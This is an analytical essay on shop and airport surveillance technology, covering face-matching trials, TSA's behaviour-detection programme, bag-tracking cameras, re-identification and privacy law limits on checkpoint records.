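| Staff check failed, according to the Commissioner | up to 13 | 0.7% |
| The same, including cases with unclear records | 117 | 6.7% |
| Alerts without a confirmed match | 534 | 31% |

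Staff asked two of the nine people in Scarlatti's count to leave. Foodstuffs says its alerts were right more than 98% of the time, but staff confirmed only 1,208 of the 1,742, so this figure must count many unconfirmed alerts as correct. The failures of the staff check also include cases where staff approached someone without the required double check, and some of those people may have been correctly matched. Poor notes explain most of the 117 cases. In 70 of them, it was unclear from the notes whether the person matched and whether staff had approached them.

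Scarlatti also compared staff approaches with and without the software, and no British retailer has published such a comparison. Its best judgement, which Sagen quotes from the Commissioner's report, is that face matching probably makes staff more likely to approach an innocent person, because they approach more people. Scarlatti concluded that the roughly 100 serious events avoided in the trial outweighed the nine mistaken approaches. Many people would agree, though this leaves out everyone else whose face the cameras scanned.

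The Commissioner accepted that the system had been effective, especially against serious violence, but asked for "a degree of caution" in reading the results. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) explains that developers abroad built the software without enough training data on New Zealand's population, so it may be less accurate for Māori and Pacific people. Recording the ethnicity of misidentified people would have helped to test this, but the shops did not do so. The Commissioner found the trial lawful because of its safeguards, but Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the finding is "not a green light" for other shops.

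Sagen also objects that the Commissioner's office proposed the trial and the company that wanted the system paid for the evaluation, so both had reasons to hope for success. Sagen further argues that the deterrent effect of cameras fades. Later figures fit this, though only weakly. In Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the evaluator estimates that the system avoided 369 serious incidents from the start of the trial to the beginning of July 2026. If 115 of those fell within the trial, the average number avoided dropped from about 16 a month to about 12. The estimated reduction in serious harm is 13% over the whole period, against 16% for the trial alone. Chance could easily produce these differences. The assessment also estimates reductions of 23% in shoplifting and 31% in breaches of bans.

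Scarlatti found no detectable change in sales at the trial shops relative to the co-operative's other shops, which suggests that few customers changed their shopping habits because of the cameras. But Sagen points out that people in many New Zealand towns have no real choice of supermarket.

This evidence cannot simply be applied to gesture software or item tracking. The New Zealand system worked by recognising people who had caused trouble before, which a system that keeps no identities cannot do. Foodstuffs considered cameras that detect suspicious behaviour and rejected them for this reason. Nobody seems to have published a trial with comparison shops for Veesion's product or a similar one.

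### How much checkpoint theft is there to prevent?

Nobody seems to publish figures on how often passengers steal from each other at airport checkpoints. TSA has released data on the claims that travellers file against it for lost, damaged or stolen property, but these also cover checked luggage and allege that the agency was responsible. If another passenger takes someone's laptop, the owner may go to the airport police instead, or assume they left it somewhere.

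Forgotten items are a much bigger problem than theft. TSA has said that travellers leave behind 90,000 to 100,000 items at its checkpoints every month, or roughly one for every 800 passengers. If thefts are as rare as one bag in 100,000, the rate assumed earlier for the false-alarm calculation, forgotten items outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. Nearly all the benefit of a system like CLASP would then come from returning property to its owner. To do that, the system only has to alert an officer when a passenger is leaving without a bag, and a mistake leads to a short conversation with the passenger. Accusing people of taking the wrong bag would add most of the risk and very little of the benefit.

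### SPOT, the airport test that lasted a decade

The longest trial of behaviour detection at checkpoints relied on human observers. In the TSA's SPOT programme (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), officers watched the queue for signs of stress, fear or deception and assigned points for each one. Passengers with enough points faced extra questions and a search, and officers could call the police if they were still suspicious.

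There is a serious argument for watching people as well as objects. Raphael Ron, an Israeli expert on aviation security, notes that the box cutters used by the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were not prohibited items at the time. He says terrorists can rely on detection machines to miss whatever the machines weren't designed to find. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*, which sets out Ron's argument, adds that Israel has avoided major attacks on its airports and airlines for over 40 years, but that nobody has established how much its methods contributed. Those methods also include long interviews and profiling, which would be difficult to use in the United States because of its laws and passenger numbers.

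TSA began deploying SPOT in the 2007 fiscal year. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised TSA for doing so without first validating the method. According to GAO, the programme's first four years led to about 152,000 referrals for extra screening and about 1,100 arrests, mostly over immigration status, outstanding warrants or false documents. Fewer than one referral in 100 led to an arrest, and GAO could not tell whether any of those arrested was a terrorist.

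By 2013 TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), and it had 3,000 officers, according to The Washington Times (2013). GAO examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies of deception over 60 years. People who judged by behaviour did no better than chance, or only slightly better, with 54% of their judgements correct compared with 50% for guessing. If liars are rare and observers are equally accurate with liars and honest people, a passenger they pick out is only about 17% more likely to be lying than an average passenger (54 divided by 46 is 1.17), so almost everyone picked out is honest.

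GAO also found that referral rates varied so much between airports that officers could hardly have been applying the signs in the same way. It thought flaws in DHS's own 2011 study, which had found SPOT far better than random selection, limited the study's usefulness. For instance, officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random, and this could have affected how closely they looked at them.

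The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, rejected GAO's recommendation to limit SPOT's funding until the evidence improved, partly because it disagreed with the analysis of the behavioral signs. Supporters of SPOT could also argue that most studies of lying use volunteers with little to lose, whereas a person carrying a bomb has much to hide. That is a fair criticism of the studies, but it is not evidence that the officers could spot such a person. GAO therefore asked Congress to consider the lack of evidence when deciding on funding.

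TSA then revised its list of signs and cited 178 sources to support it. GAO reviewed all of them in 2017 and found that only three provided valid evidence, covering 8 of the 36 signs. Many of the rest were news articles, opinion pieces or presentations. By then TSA had begun moving the specialist officers into its ordinary screening teams, and the separate job disappeared, though screeners trained in the method could still use it. TSA's recent interest in video analytics for suspicious behaviour raises the same question of whether valid evidence supports such detection.

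### From officers to software

Software would reduce one of SPOT's problems, which is that a passenger's chance of being searched depends partly on which officer is working. It applies the same threshold at every airport, at least where the cameras and lighting are similar. It could also measure small movements that officers miss.

Detecting behavioural signs consistently helps only if the signs reveal intent. GAO cited a 2008 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, which found no scientific evidence that signs of fear or nervousness reveal what a person intends to do. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* quotes the passage and adds that innocent people are often nervous around TSA officers. A camera that measures nervousness perfectly would still flag people who are afraid of flying or late for their plane. Developers also have almost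 no footage of real attackers, so they would have to train the software on actors or on whatever counts as unusual behaviour.

The case against SPOT applies much less to gesture software in shops, which looks for an act, such as putting a bottle into a coat, and does not have to infer a state of mind. An employee can look at the clip and see whether the bottle went into the coat. The software's problems are poor detection of real thefts and customers who put things in their coats and then pay. The case against SPOT applies even less to item tracking at a checkpoint, since the question of who picked up a bag has a definite answer. But software at the same checkpoint that flags "abnormal behaviour", as Lauretta AI's design does, is much closer to what GAO criticised.

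### What milder measures can do

The best evidence on alternatives in shops comes from a small experiment that David Farrington and colleagues reported in 1993. In nine British electrical shops, they tested security tags on goods, a new shop layout and uniformed guards against shops with no change. They counted specific items on the shelves to see what was missing, which is more reliable than using incident reports. Tags reduced theft, and the reduction lasted. The new layout also reduced theft at first, but its effect was wearing off after six weeks, and the guards made no difference.

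These results are awkward for both sides of the argument. Campaigners often suggest more staff as the obvious milder measure, but in this experiment a guard had no effect. The measure that worked best, the tag, records nothing about customers, including their faces. It sets off an alarm at the door if someone takes out an item that the till has not cleared, although it can raise false alarms too. A supermarket cannot tag every item, but it can tag spirits, razor blades and steaks, which are among the things thieves like most.

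Locked cabinets also protect goods without recording anyone. But honest customers have to find an employee with a key, and the shop loses sales when some of them give up and buy elsewhere. A retailer may prefer cameras because customers hardly notice them, while a privacy campaigner may prefer cabinets because everyone can see what they do.

Poundland reported 11% fewer violent incidents against staff after it gave them body cameras. This is another before-and-after figure with no comparison shops. Body cameras also record people, but usually only when an employee switches them on, so most shoppers never appear in the footage.

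Before face matching, Foodstuffs tried more security, staff training, better shop layouts and, in smaller shops, fog cannons, which fill a room with thick mist during a robbery. It argues that guards forget faces, change shifts and leave, so none of these measures lets staff identify a known offender before the person acts. That is true, but it defines the purpose so narrowly that hardly anything except face matching could achieve it. If the purpose is to reduce assaults, a shop needs to know how many a second guard would prevent. The trial had no group of shops with extra guards instead of cameras, and Sagen argues that because the comparison broke down, there is no way to tell whether a less intrusive option would have worked. In Foodstuffs' survey, a majority of customers preferred more security staff in principle. A separate national survey found that 79% of adults would accept face matching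 in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%, so the public may not see guards and face matching as competing options.

Cameras may also add little where many police or staff are already present, and more in a shop with one employee on a late shift. According to Midy, the French evaluation committee noted that the heavy police presence at the 2024 Olympics limited the practical use of the software.

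Airports also have cheap options. An officer can hold back a passenger's tray until the body scanner is free, so that the bag does not come out of the X-ray machine several minutes before its owner. A better layout can keep the end of the belt in view of people waiting to be scanned. TSA already advises passengers to tape their contact details to their laptops, which would help with the thousands of items forgotten every month without a camera. Nobody seems to have measured how many losses these steps prevent, so we can't tell whether CLASP would prevent more.

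## What do the records reveal, and who can see them?

A tracking system produces records about everyone in view, even if it prevents no thefts. Airports and shops also hold names, times and payments, and anyone who can compare these with a nameless track can often work out whose it is. So the records may not be anonymous, although developers often describe them that way if the software does no face matching.

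### An identifier that expires at the exit

Lauretta AI's proposal for American checkpoints makes the clearest promise of anonymity. According to DHS, the software would "anonymously monitor" passengers and their belongings without biometric data. Its temporary identifier would expire at the exit, which would prevent one obvious abuse, since nobody could look up the same identifier on the passenger's next trip.

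DHS did not promise to delete the CCTV footage or the log of events, though. A log entry showing that passenger 212 put down a grey suitcase at 9:14 still describes a real person after the number has expired.

A passenger tracked by camera at the security belt showed ID a few minutes earlier. Suppose a lane handles 150 passengers an hour, or one every 24 seconds. If the ID desk stores each name with the time, and the camera records when each passenger reaches the belt, most names can be matched to tracks by order alone. Where people overtake each other and several names are possible, coat colour will often identify the right one. Some ID desks also use face matching. In TSA's Touchless Identity Solution, which is optional, software compares a live picture of the passenger with photos they gave the government earlier, such as a passport photo.

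An operator could also attach a name when the passenger scans a boarding pass at the gate, possibly in front of another camera. Nobody seems to have documented an operator joining such records to an item track, but it would require no new cameras.

In a shop, the time on a card payment can link a customer's track to the card, and a loyalty account usually adds a name and address. A checkout-free shop needs a means of payment before the customer picks anything up, so it can link the whole visit to an account. A customer who pays cash at an ordinary till and has no loyalty card is much harder to name.

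### Recognising people without their faces

Software can also follow people from one set of cameras to another by their appearance, which engineers call re-identification. It turns each picture of a person into a list of numbers, and pictures of the same person get similar lists. Given a new picture, it ranks the stored ones by similarity. Researchers usually report first-match accuracy, the share of searches in which the top-ranked picture shows the right person.

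Clothes make a large difference. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) reports these results for a recent method:

| Collection of pictures | First match right, same clothes | First match right, changed clothes |
|---|---|---|
| PRCC, 221 people | 100% | 68% |
| LTCC, 152 people | 89% | 54% |
| VC-Clothes, 512 video-game characters | 96% | 90% |

*Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports scores of 96.5% and 86.8% on two standard collections. In *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) describe recognition after a change of clothes as an open problem, because the software has to rely on subtle cues such as body shape.

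A passenger normally wears the same clothes from the checkpoint to the gate, so the higher figures are a better guide for airports. A customer who returns to a shop a week later is probably wearing different clothes. An operator who deletes temporary identifiers but keeps the footage could therefore track a passenger again the same day, but would find it harder to link a customer's visits a week apart.

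These tests are easier than a real search in some ways. The right person is always among the stored pictures, which show at most a few thousand people. A large airport has tens of thousands of passengers a day, many of them in dark jackets. Some methods also use the face when it is visible, but a ceiling camera seldom shows it. However, someone searching an airport's footage can narrow the search by time and place, and look through the ten best matches instead of trusting the first.

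### What a stick figure gives away

Some shoplifting detectors discard the picture and keep only a skeleton of points on the body. Rashvand and colleagues call the shop recordings they reduced to skeletons anonymised, and Yao and colleagues say the same of theirs. The skeletons hide faces, skin colour and clothes from anyone who receives the data, but they preserve body proportions and a person's way of moving, both of which can identify someone.

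In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) measured how much identifying information remains in skeleton recordings of 40 people. They trained software on labelled recordings of all 40, then tested it on recordings from other camera angles. It named the right person in 75% of clips, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

They then built a program that disguises the skeletons by shifting each joint slightly, based on the person's earlier movements. Software that had never seen disguised skeletons identified the right person only 10% of the time. But an attacker who obtains the program can disguise known recordings and train software on them, which raised identification to 43%, and to 49% for the strongest attacker. Carr and colleagues conclude that their method reduces the leak but "does not anonymize".

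The danger in a shop is probably smaller. The test used three-dimensional skeletons, while the shop recordings have 17 two-dimensional points per person, filmed from high on the wall. The attacker also needed labelled recordings of each person. Nobody seems to have tried to identify the customers in the two shop collections. But Carr and colleagues cite a study that identified 55,541 users of virtual-reality headsets with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movements, so movement data can single people out of very large groups when the measurements are precise.

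### A log of every traveller and every item

Lauretta AI proposed discarding its record of each passenger, but the Toshiba design deliberately keeps identities. In *Intelligent TSA Screening System*, Shevtsov, Tuchak and colleagues propose a camera at the entrance to the X-ray belt that recognises travellers by face, clothing, body shape or movement and links them to their belongings. The system then logs all detected items, the travellers' identities and their actions. The published design does not specify when the log would be deleted.

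Shevtsov and colleagues sensibly point out that travellers could use the log to recover lost property and settle disputes. Ana and Ben, whose labels the software swapped in the earlier example, might need such a record to show what happened. But the log would cover everyone who passed through, including the great majority who lost nothing. It is only a design, and no airport is known to use it.

### What an item record can show

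Such a log is more sensitive when it describes the items in more detail. The CLASP detector recognises people and bags, so its record of a visit might show only that passenger 2 owned one bag. The footage shows more, which can include medicines that passengers take out of their luggage to declare, or a prayer book or religious head covering in a tray. Lauretta AI's project also proposed connecting the tracking to baggage and body-scanning software. If the operator stored the results together, one record could cover the contents of a bag and a medical device under its owner's clothes.

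General-purpose vision-language models, like the one Yagersew used to check shop clips, can describe a picture in words. An operator could run one over stored footage long after the passengers had left, so better detection would not necessarily require better cameras.

Shop records can also reveal health and religion, through the purchase of a pregnancy test, a test for a sexually transmitted infection or candles for a religious holiday. Groups of ordinary products can be revealing too. In 2012 Charles Duhigg reported in *The New York Times* that the American chain Target had found about 25 products that together helped it estimate, from purchase records alone, which customers were pregnant.

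Item tracking also reveals what a customer considered but did not buy. If someone picks up a pregnancy test, reads the box and puts it back, the receipt won't show it. A checkout-free shop has to detect both movements to get the bill right, so it can learn that the customer hesitated. It doesn't need to keep that information after the customer has paid, but a marketing department would find it useful.

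Both kinds of system can also show who was with whom. At a checkpoint, recording families and friends as groups could prevent many of the false positives that occur when relatives collect each other's bags, but it would also give the operator a record of people's companions.

### Later uses in the developers' own documents

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one given when it was collected. Developers' plans for tracking systems already include some possible secondary uses. ALERT doesn't explain what it means by the risk-based screening that CLASP should allow. It could mean opening a lane for people with little luggage, or searching someone because the software flagged the way they handled a bag as odd.

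The slides by Karanam and colleagues start with practical questions, such as how much a new queue layout speeds things up and how many bags the average passenger brings. Their list of next steps includes analysis after the checkpoint, such as "tag and track", which usually means that an operator marks a person on one camera and software follows them on the others. This would help police find a thief before a flight leaves, but it would also turn a tool for counting bags into one for following people round the terminal. The slides propose this as future research, and there is no sign that an airport has done it with the system.

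The DHS-funded project at Analytical AI aims to go further. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the algorithms are meant to link objects to people from the time they enter an area until they leave, and to look back almost in real time to find who handled an abandoned bag. Nobody knows in advance who will abandon a bag, so the system has to keep recent tracks of everyone. It could delete the tracks after an hour, but not as soon as a person walks away from the camera.

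In shops, the best-documented secondary use of recordings is training software. Yao and colleagues trained their detectors on ten consecutive days of CCTV footage from a shop that gave them access. The footage showed ordinary customers rather than research volunteers.

The proposed regular retraining would make this permanent, and it would collect data on people because they seem innocent. In its favour, the system works with pose skeletons, and the training can run on equipment in the shop.

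### Shared lists and shared reports

Shops began by sharing records of the few people whom staff suspect. KQED reports that SAFR Guard, which has a shared watchlist, keeps records on suspects for up to 12 months and deletes encrypted images and general CCTV footage after 30 days. Facewatch also lets shops add people they suspect of theft, assault or abuse. Forecourt Trader explains that a subscribing shop receives an alert when one of these people comes in. Over 125 retailers use the system, according to Biometric Update.

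Pooling watchlists between shops is useful because a thief can move on to the next shop, and a shop assistant may want to know that the person at the door has attacked someone elsewhere. But pooling also gives one employee's accusation a much wider effect. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports that the whistleblower who alleged malicious entries had been a security guard at a shop with Facewatch. A malicious entry on a single shop's list excludes the victim from that shop, while one on a pooled list can also exclude them from others nearby.

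Auror describes its platform as the opposite of this. Its live face matching, launched in Britain in July 2026, does not create lists shared between retailers, and police cannot open a retailer's list, Tarre reports. But retailers do post descriptions of suspects, video and the value of stolen goods on the platform, according to South West Londoner's *Greggs and Primark roll out new shoplifter-busting tech across the UK*. They can also match a suspect to offences in other shops through profiles that resemble social media pages. The bakery chain Greggs has put the platform into 2,096 shops and says it works "in collaboration with other retailers". Auror says Asda's reports were also combined with those of other users to support investigations.

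So the claim that Auror shares no watchlists can be true while retailers still exchange detailed information about suspects:

| Record | Who can use it, beyond the shop that made it | Police |
|---|---|---|
| SAFR Guard watchlist | Other retailers with the software, according to Hepner | The company denies any connection |
| Facewatch watchlist | Other subscribing shops | Alerts planned for the "most serious offenders" |
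| Auror live watchlist | Nobody outside the retailer, according to Auror | No access, according to Auror |
| Auror incident reports | Other retailers on the platform | Direct reporting in some areas |

Tesco's decision to adopt the platform with retrospective face matching matters because of the chain's size. During its trial, staff at a security centre in Daventry worked only with recorded footage, according to Auror. In Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026), the group's director, Silkie Carlo, calls such platforms "privatised policing systems" and objects to "daily digital ID checks" on shoppers.

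That last phrase fits live matching at the door much better than the method Tesco tested. If staff compare a still of a suspect only with pictures from other incidents, the search excludes customers who were never in an incident report. The larger concern is how easily the software can change. When Morrisons joined the platform, it insisted that Auror did not use face matching, according to The Grocer's *Morrisons adds new crime reporting software*. Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's rolls out Facewatch LFR, Tesco gets retrospective with Auror* reports that Auror had launched a face-matching tool by January 2026. Live matching followed six months later. Retailers have to choose these functions, but they no longer need a new supplier or database. Tesco has also invested in Auror through a venture fund it shares with four other grocers, so it has a financial interest in the platform's growth.

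### Police and immigration officers

British retailers have passed footage to the police for years, and software makes it more useful. According to Fortune (2023), large chains including Tesco, Sainsbury's and the Co-op put £600,000 into Project Pegasus, a police effort against organised shoplifting in which officers use face matching on shops' CCTV images. Police can also search such images against their national database. Liberty Investigates' *Police across UK equipped with live facial recognition bodycams* reports that these searches have risen steeply and that the police have unlawfully kept pictures of hundreds of thousands of innocent people. A false match on a shop's footage could therefore point police to someone who has never been in the shop.

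Auror lets shops report shoplifting directly to the police. In a trial in Devon and Cornwall, this cut the average time taken to record a report from 53 hours to six, South West Londoner reports, a clear gain for shops that complain of police neglect. Facewatch's planned alerts are more intrusive, since they would tell officers where a listed person is at that moment. Stan reports that the company will reserve them for the "worst offenders". Whether they stay rare will depend on how Facewatch and its customers define that group.

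According to KQED, the civil-liberties group ACLU found that the US grocery chain Wegmans shares information with law enforcement. SAFR says it has never given shopper data to any government agency, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and has never received a subpoena or court order for it. Nobody seems to have documented immigration officers obtaining face-matching or item records from a shop.

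ICE does buy other commercial data about people's movements. It has awarded Thomson Reuters up to $21.6 million for licence-plate data, according to Crow's Nest's *Sainsbury's banned a 58-year-old customer…* (2026). In December 2025 *The New York Times* reported that TSA was also sending ICE lists of passengers several times a week, so that ICE could look for people it wanted to deport. The names came from flight bookings, which TSA already held for security checks, and not from cameras. But the Department of Homeland Security, which includes both agencies, would also hold any checkpoint log with names in it, and that log would show where in the airport a person was.

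### Do people behave differently when watched?

A chilling effect occurs when people change their lawful behaviour because they know or suspect that they are being watched. There is little direct evidence of this in shops or at checkpoints. Hepner told KQED that he now avoids bars in San Francisco's Castro district that scan customers' faces, because a list of people who visit gay bars could become dangerous under a hostile government. This is only one person's account, and he campaigns on the subject.

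In a survey reported by the London Policing Ethics Panel in 2019, 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used live face matching. But people do not always act as they say they will, and a police camera at a demonstration is a greater threat than a camera in a supermarket.

The better studies measure behaviour, but in other settings. Jon Penney found in 2016 that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass internet surveillance in June 2013, although reading them was legal. In 2015 Avi Goldfarb and colleagues studied Sweden's state alcohol shops as they changed from counter service to self-service. Wines and spirits with hard-to-pronounce names gained about 8% in market share, presumably because customers no longer had to say them to an employee. Embarrassment in front of a person can thus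 change what people buy. It is unknown whether a camera has a similar effect, and many customers hardly notice cameras.

Sales held steady in the New Zealand supermarket trial, but this is only weak evidence against a chilling effect, because a customer's decision to buy her pregnancy test somewhere else might not show up in total sales.

People who defend these systems reply that ordinary CCTV already records everyone, and that shoppers have long accepted it. This is a good argument against the idea that item tracking ends privacy in shops, because a manager with a reason to look could always review old footage. But reviewing it takes time. The shop that Yao and colleagues studied runs six cameras for 12 hours a day, producing about 72 hours of footage. One person watching one recording at a time would need nine eight-hour shifts to see it all, so nobody watches most of it, and the shop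 eventually records over it.

Software that stores what it detects removes that protection. A manager could then list, in seconds, everyone who picked up a certain medicine this month. A system that analyses a clip, finds nothing and discards the result adds much less to what CCTV already does. The reply is therefore stronger for a gesture detector that keeps only its flags than for a system that logs every item.

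### Designs that keep less

A shop that processes images on the camera or on a computer in the shop need not send footage of everyone to a supplier. SAFR says it works this way for shoppers who match nobody on its list, and deletes their data at once. The police cannot later obtain the deleted data. Local processing does not protect shoppers from the shop itself, which may keep its ordinary CCTV footage.

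Leaving out names also helps, provided that the operator makes them hard to add afterwards. An airport could store the times of ID checks in a separate system from the item tracks, and round the stored times to the nearest quarter of an hour. In the example lane, about 38 passengers would then share each time, though someone could still tell them apart by their clothes in the footage. For lost property, the software may not need a lasting description of the passenger, because it only has to recognise the owner of a bag for ten minutes.

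Disguising skeletons makes it harder for software to recognise what people are doing. Software trained on movements altered by Carr and colleagues' program recognised 84% of actions, compared with 89% for the original movements. Existing software that had not been retrained recognised only 37% of actions in the altered data. An older method, which transfers one person's movements to another person's skeleton, cut identification by a retrained attacker to 12%, but software retrained on the result recognised only 55% of actions. Nobody has tested whether a detector could still spot someone slipping a bottle into a coat.

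Deleting records early is probably the simplest of these measures, but people who are wrongly flagged need the records as evidence. An operator could largely resolve this conflict by keeping the records that led to a flag for some weeks and deleting all the others after a few hours, which would still give passengers time to notice a missing laptop. At the error rate estimated from the mock checkpoint, an airport that screens 20,000 bags a day would keep records on about 290 of them. Passengers cannot see whether the other records have been deleted, so an outside inspector would have to check.

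## What limits apply to tracking passengers at airport checkpoints?

An outside inspector can enforce only the limits that the law sets. In the United States, those limits come from the Constitution, which restricts how the government may search people, and from federal rules on records and AI. None deals specifically with cameras that link passengers to their bags.

### Searching everyone without suspicion

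The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures. A search is normally unreasonable unless officers have some reason to suspect the particular person. Checkpoints could not work under that rule because TSA searches everybody. Courts therefore treat airport screening, like inspections of gun dealers, as an administrative search, meaning one that is part of a general regulatory scheme and has a purpose other than gathering evidence of crime.

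The best-known ruling on how far screening may go is *United States v. Aukai* (2007), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. Daniel Aukai arrived at Honolulu's airport in 2003 without ID and walked through the metal detector without setting it off. Staff sent him for a second check because his boarding pass was marked "No ID", and a handheld detector sounded at his trouser pocket. Aukai said he no longer wanted to fly, but officers made him empty the pocket. They found a pipe for smoking methamphetamine, police then found the drug, and a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison.

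Earlier rulings let a passenger avoid the search by deciding not to fly. The court overruled those rulings because they allowed an attacker to keep approaching checkpoints and walk away whenever detection seemed likely. Now, once a passenger walks through the detector or puts something on the belt, they have submitted to screening and cannot back out.

The court kept one limit, taken from a 1973 decision. The search must be "no more extensive nor intensive than necessary", given current technology, to find weapons or explosives, and officers must confine it to that purpose in good faith. The search of Aukai met this limit because the officers went further only when the detector kept sounding. They first felt the outside of his pocket and then ordered him to empty it.

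The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, also upheld a checkpoint search as an administrative search in 2006. According to its opinion, the trial judge had noted that courts had not settled on a single framework for such searches. By 2007 the Supreme Court had suggested three times that airport screening is lawful without ruling on it directly, and it does not seem to have ruled on it directly since. The Aukai limit therefore binds judges only in the western states, though others can adopt it.

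### Does a log of belongings serve that purpose?

TSA could make a reasonable security case for linking bags to passengers. If the X-ray shows a gun, officers need to know at once whose bag it is. Tracking might also reveal a passenger who hands an unscreened object to someone who has already been screened. The cameras work without anyone opening a bag or touching a passenger, and passengers already put their belongings on an open belt in front of officers.

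Tracking passengers to catch thieves is harder to justify as a safety measure. A laptop that the X-ray machine has cleared is no more dangerous if a thief takes it, so knowing who picks it up does not help to find a weapon. Theft is ordinary crime, and in City of Indianapolis v. Edmond (2000), the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks at which police looked for drugs because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. The Court added that its ruling did not affect searches at airports, but its reason was the acute need to protect public safety there, which hardly covers stolen laptops.

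A real system would probably have several purposes, as CLASP does. A judge might accept a log that is kept for security and that an officer consults when someone reports a missing bag. Software that checks every passenger for theft and raises its own alarms would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because detecting theft has nothing to do with finding weapons.

Judges have been inconsistent about how far screeners may go, even in searches by hand. In 2009 a federal judge in Ohio excluded passports that screeners had found in envelopes, because the officers had gone beyond looking for weapons and explosives. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that a screener checking a bag for thin explosives could look at the photographs in it, but went too far by reading papers to confirm a suspicion of crime. In 2018 the same court let a screener open an envelope and read the names on the ID cards inside,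 though it did so in an unpublished memorandum, which does not bind later courts.

All of these cases are about what an officer may look at. No court seems to have decided whether TSA may record who put down which bag, and it may be a long time before one does. Passengers usually invoke the limit on searches when prosecutors charge them over something a search found and they want a judge to exclude it, but a passenger whom a false positive delays for ten minutes has no evidence to exclude.

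The position of the cameras matters too, because a ceiling camera may track passengers who are still waiting in the queue. Under the Aukai opinion, those passengers have not yet submitted to screening. Government lawyers argued in that case that screening could lawfully begin earlier, for instance when a passenger joins the queue, but the court did not decide the question.

### Is a ten-minute log a search at all?

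The Fourth Amendment applies only to searches and seizures, so the government could avoid these difficulties by showing that the log is neither. Watching what people do in plain view is normally not a search. But in Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that obtaining seven days of a man's phone-location records was a search, for which police generally need a warrant. Police investigating robberies had obtained 127 days of his records, with about 101 location points a day.

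There are strong reasons to think that Carpenter does not apply to checkpoint logs. A log covers only minutes in one room, where most people expect cameras. The Court also called its decision narrow and said that it did not call into question conventional tools "such as security cameras".

The opposing argument starts from the Court's reasons. The majority was concerned that phone companies collect location data automatically, that people can hardly avoid this collection, and that police can use the data to look back at anyone's past movements. The same is true of a log that covers every passenger, since nobody can fly without passing the checkpoint. The log also describes people's belongings, which the Fourth Amendment explicitly protects. And a person who flies every week passes through about a hundred checkpoints a year, so linked logs would cover much more than ten minutes.

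A ruling on Baltimore's police shows how judges might treat a log of passengers that leaves out their names. Planes photographed the city for up to 12 hours a day, and the police kept the pictures for 45 days. People appeared only as dots. In 2021 the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states held, by eight votes to seven, that using these pictures was a search, because police could work out who the dots were by combining them with other information. Officers could identify passengers in the same way by combining a temporary identifier with the times of ID checks.

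Carpenter is a poor fit for a log that TSA deletes the same day, but a much better fit for one that it keeps for months and links to names. But no ruling on checkpoints sets a deadline for deletion.

### When a flag leads to a stop

Holding a passenger on suspicion of theft goes beyond screening, so police need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to that person. Courts have not set a percentage for how likely guilt must be. The checkpoint system in the earlier calculation would produce about 1,450 false positives for each correct flag, so a flag from it would be very weak grounds for holding someone, though the video clip might still persuade an officer.

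Software also complicates the distinction between objective and subjective grounds for a search, which mattered at an earlier stage of Aukai's case. In 2006 a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges upheld his second check partly because an objective fact, his missing ID, had triggered it. They left open whether they would have decided the same way if staff had picked him out by subjective judgement. A metal detector's alarm counts as objective, while a SPOT officer's impression probably would not. Behaviour-detection software applies one test to everybody, as a metal detector does, but the test reflects its developers' idea of what looks suspicious. The 2007 opinion replaced the 2006 one, so the panel's reservation is not binding, but a court may well have to settle the point if TSA starts to use such software.

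### Rules that depend on how staff search

The E-Government Act of 2002 also requires federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment when a system handles information that can identify people. The DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary* describes the assessment as an analysis of how the system collects, stores, shares and protects such information. The agency assesses its own system and needs no outside approval. TSA might also conclude that a tracker that uses temporary identifiers handles no identifying information, though that conclusion would be hard to defend if the footage shows faces.

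The Privacy Act of 1974 gives people stronger rights. An agency must publish a notice of each system of records, restrict whom it shares them with and, with exceptions, let people see and correct their own. But the Act covers only records that the agency retrieves by a person's name or by an identifying number or symbol assigned to that person. Courts look at how staff actually retrieve the records and not at how they could. The same log could therefore fall inside or outside the Act:

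| How staff look up an entry | Does the Privacy Act apply? |
|---|---|
| By the passenger's name | Yes |
| By the number of the passenger's ID document | Yes |
| By a temporary identifier, such as P2 | Open to argument |
| By time and item, such as "grey suitcase, 9:14" | Probably not |

A passenger could argue that P2 is a number assigned to one person, which is what the Act requires. TSA could reply that P2 identifies nobody after the visit. An officer searching by time and item could find the suitcase's owner within seconds, but the owner would have no right under the Act to see the entry.

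The Act also protects only US citizens and permanent residents, and binds only federal agencies and the contractors that run their record systems. Cities, counties and local authorities run most large American airports and often own the cameras in the terminal. The Act does not apply to a tracker that such an airport runs for its own purposes, even when the cameras cover the queue for a TSA checkpoint.

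### Duties for "high-impact" AI

Since April 2025, federal agencies have had to meet extra requirements for AI that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls high-impact. The definition, quoted in Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), an agency must test the system before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train staff, build in a fail-safe, provide a way to appeal and let users give feedback. OMB told agencies to discontinue any high-impact use that did not comply by 3 April 2026. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt, so TSA could probably try a tracker at one airport first.

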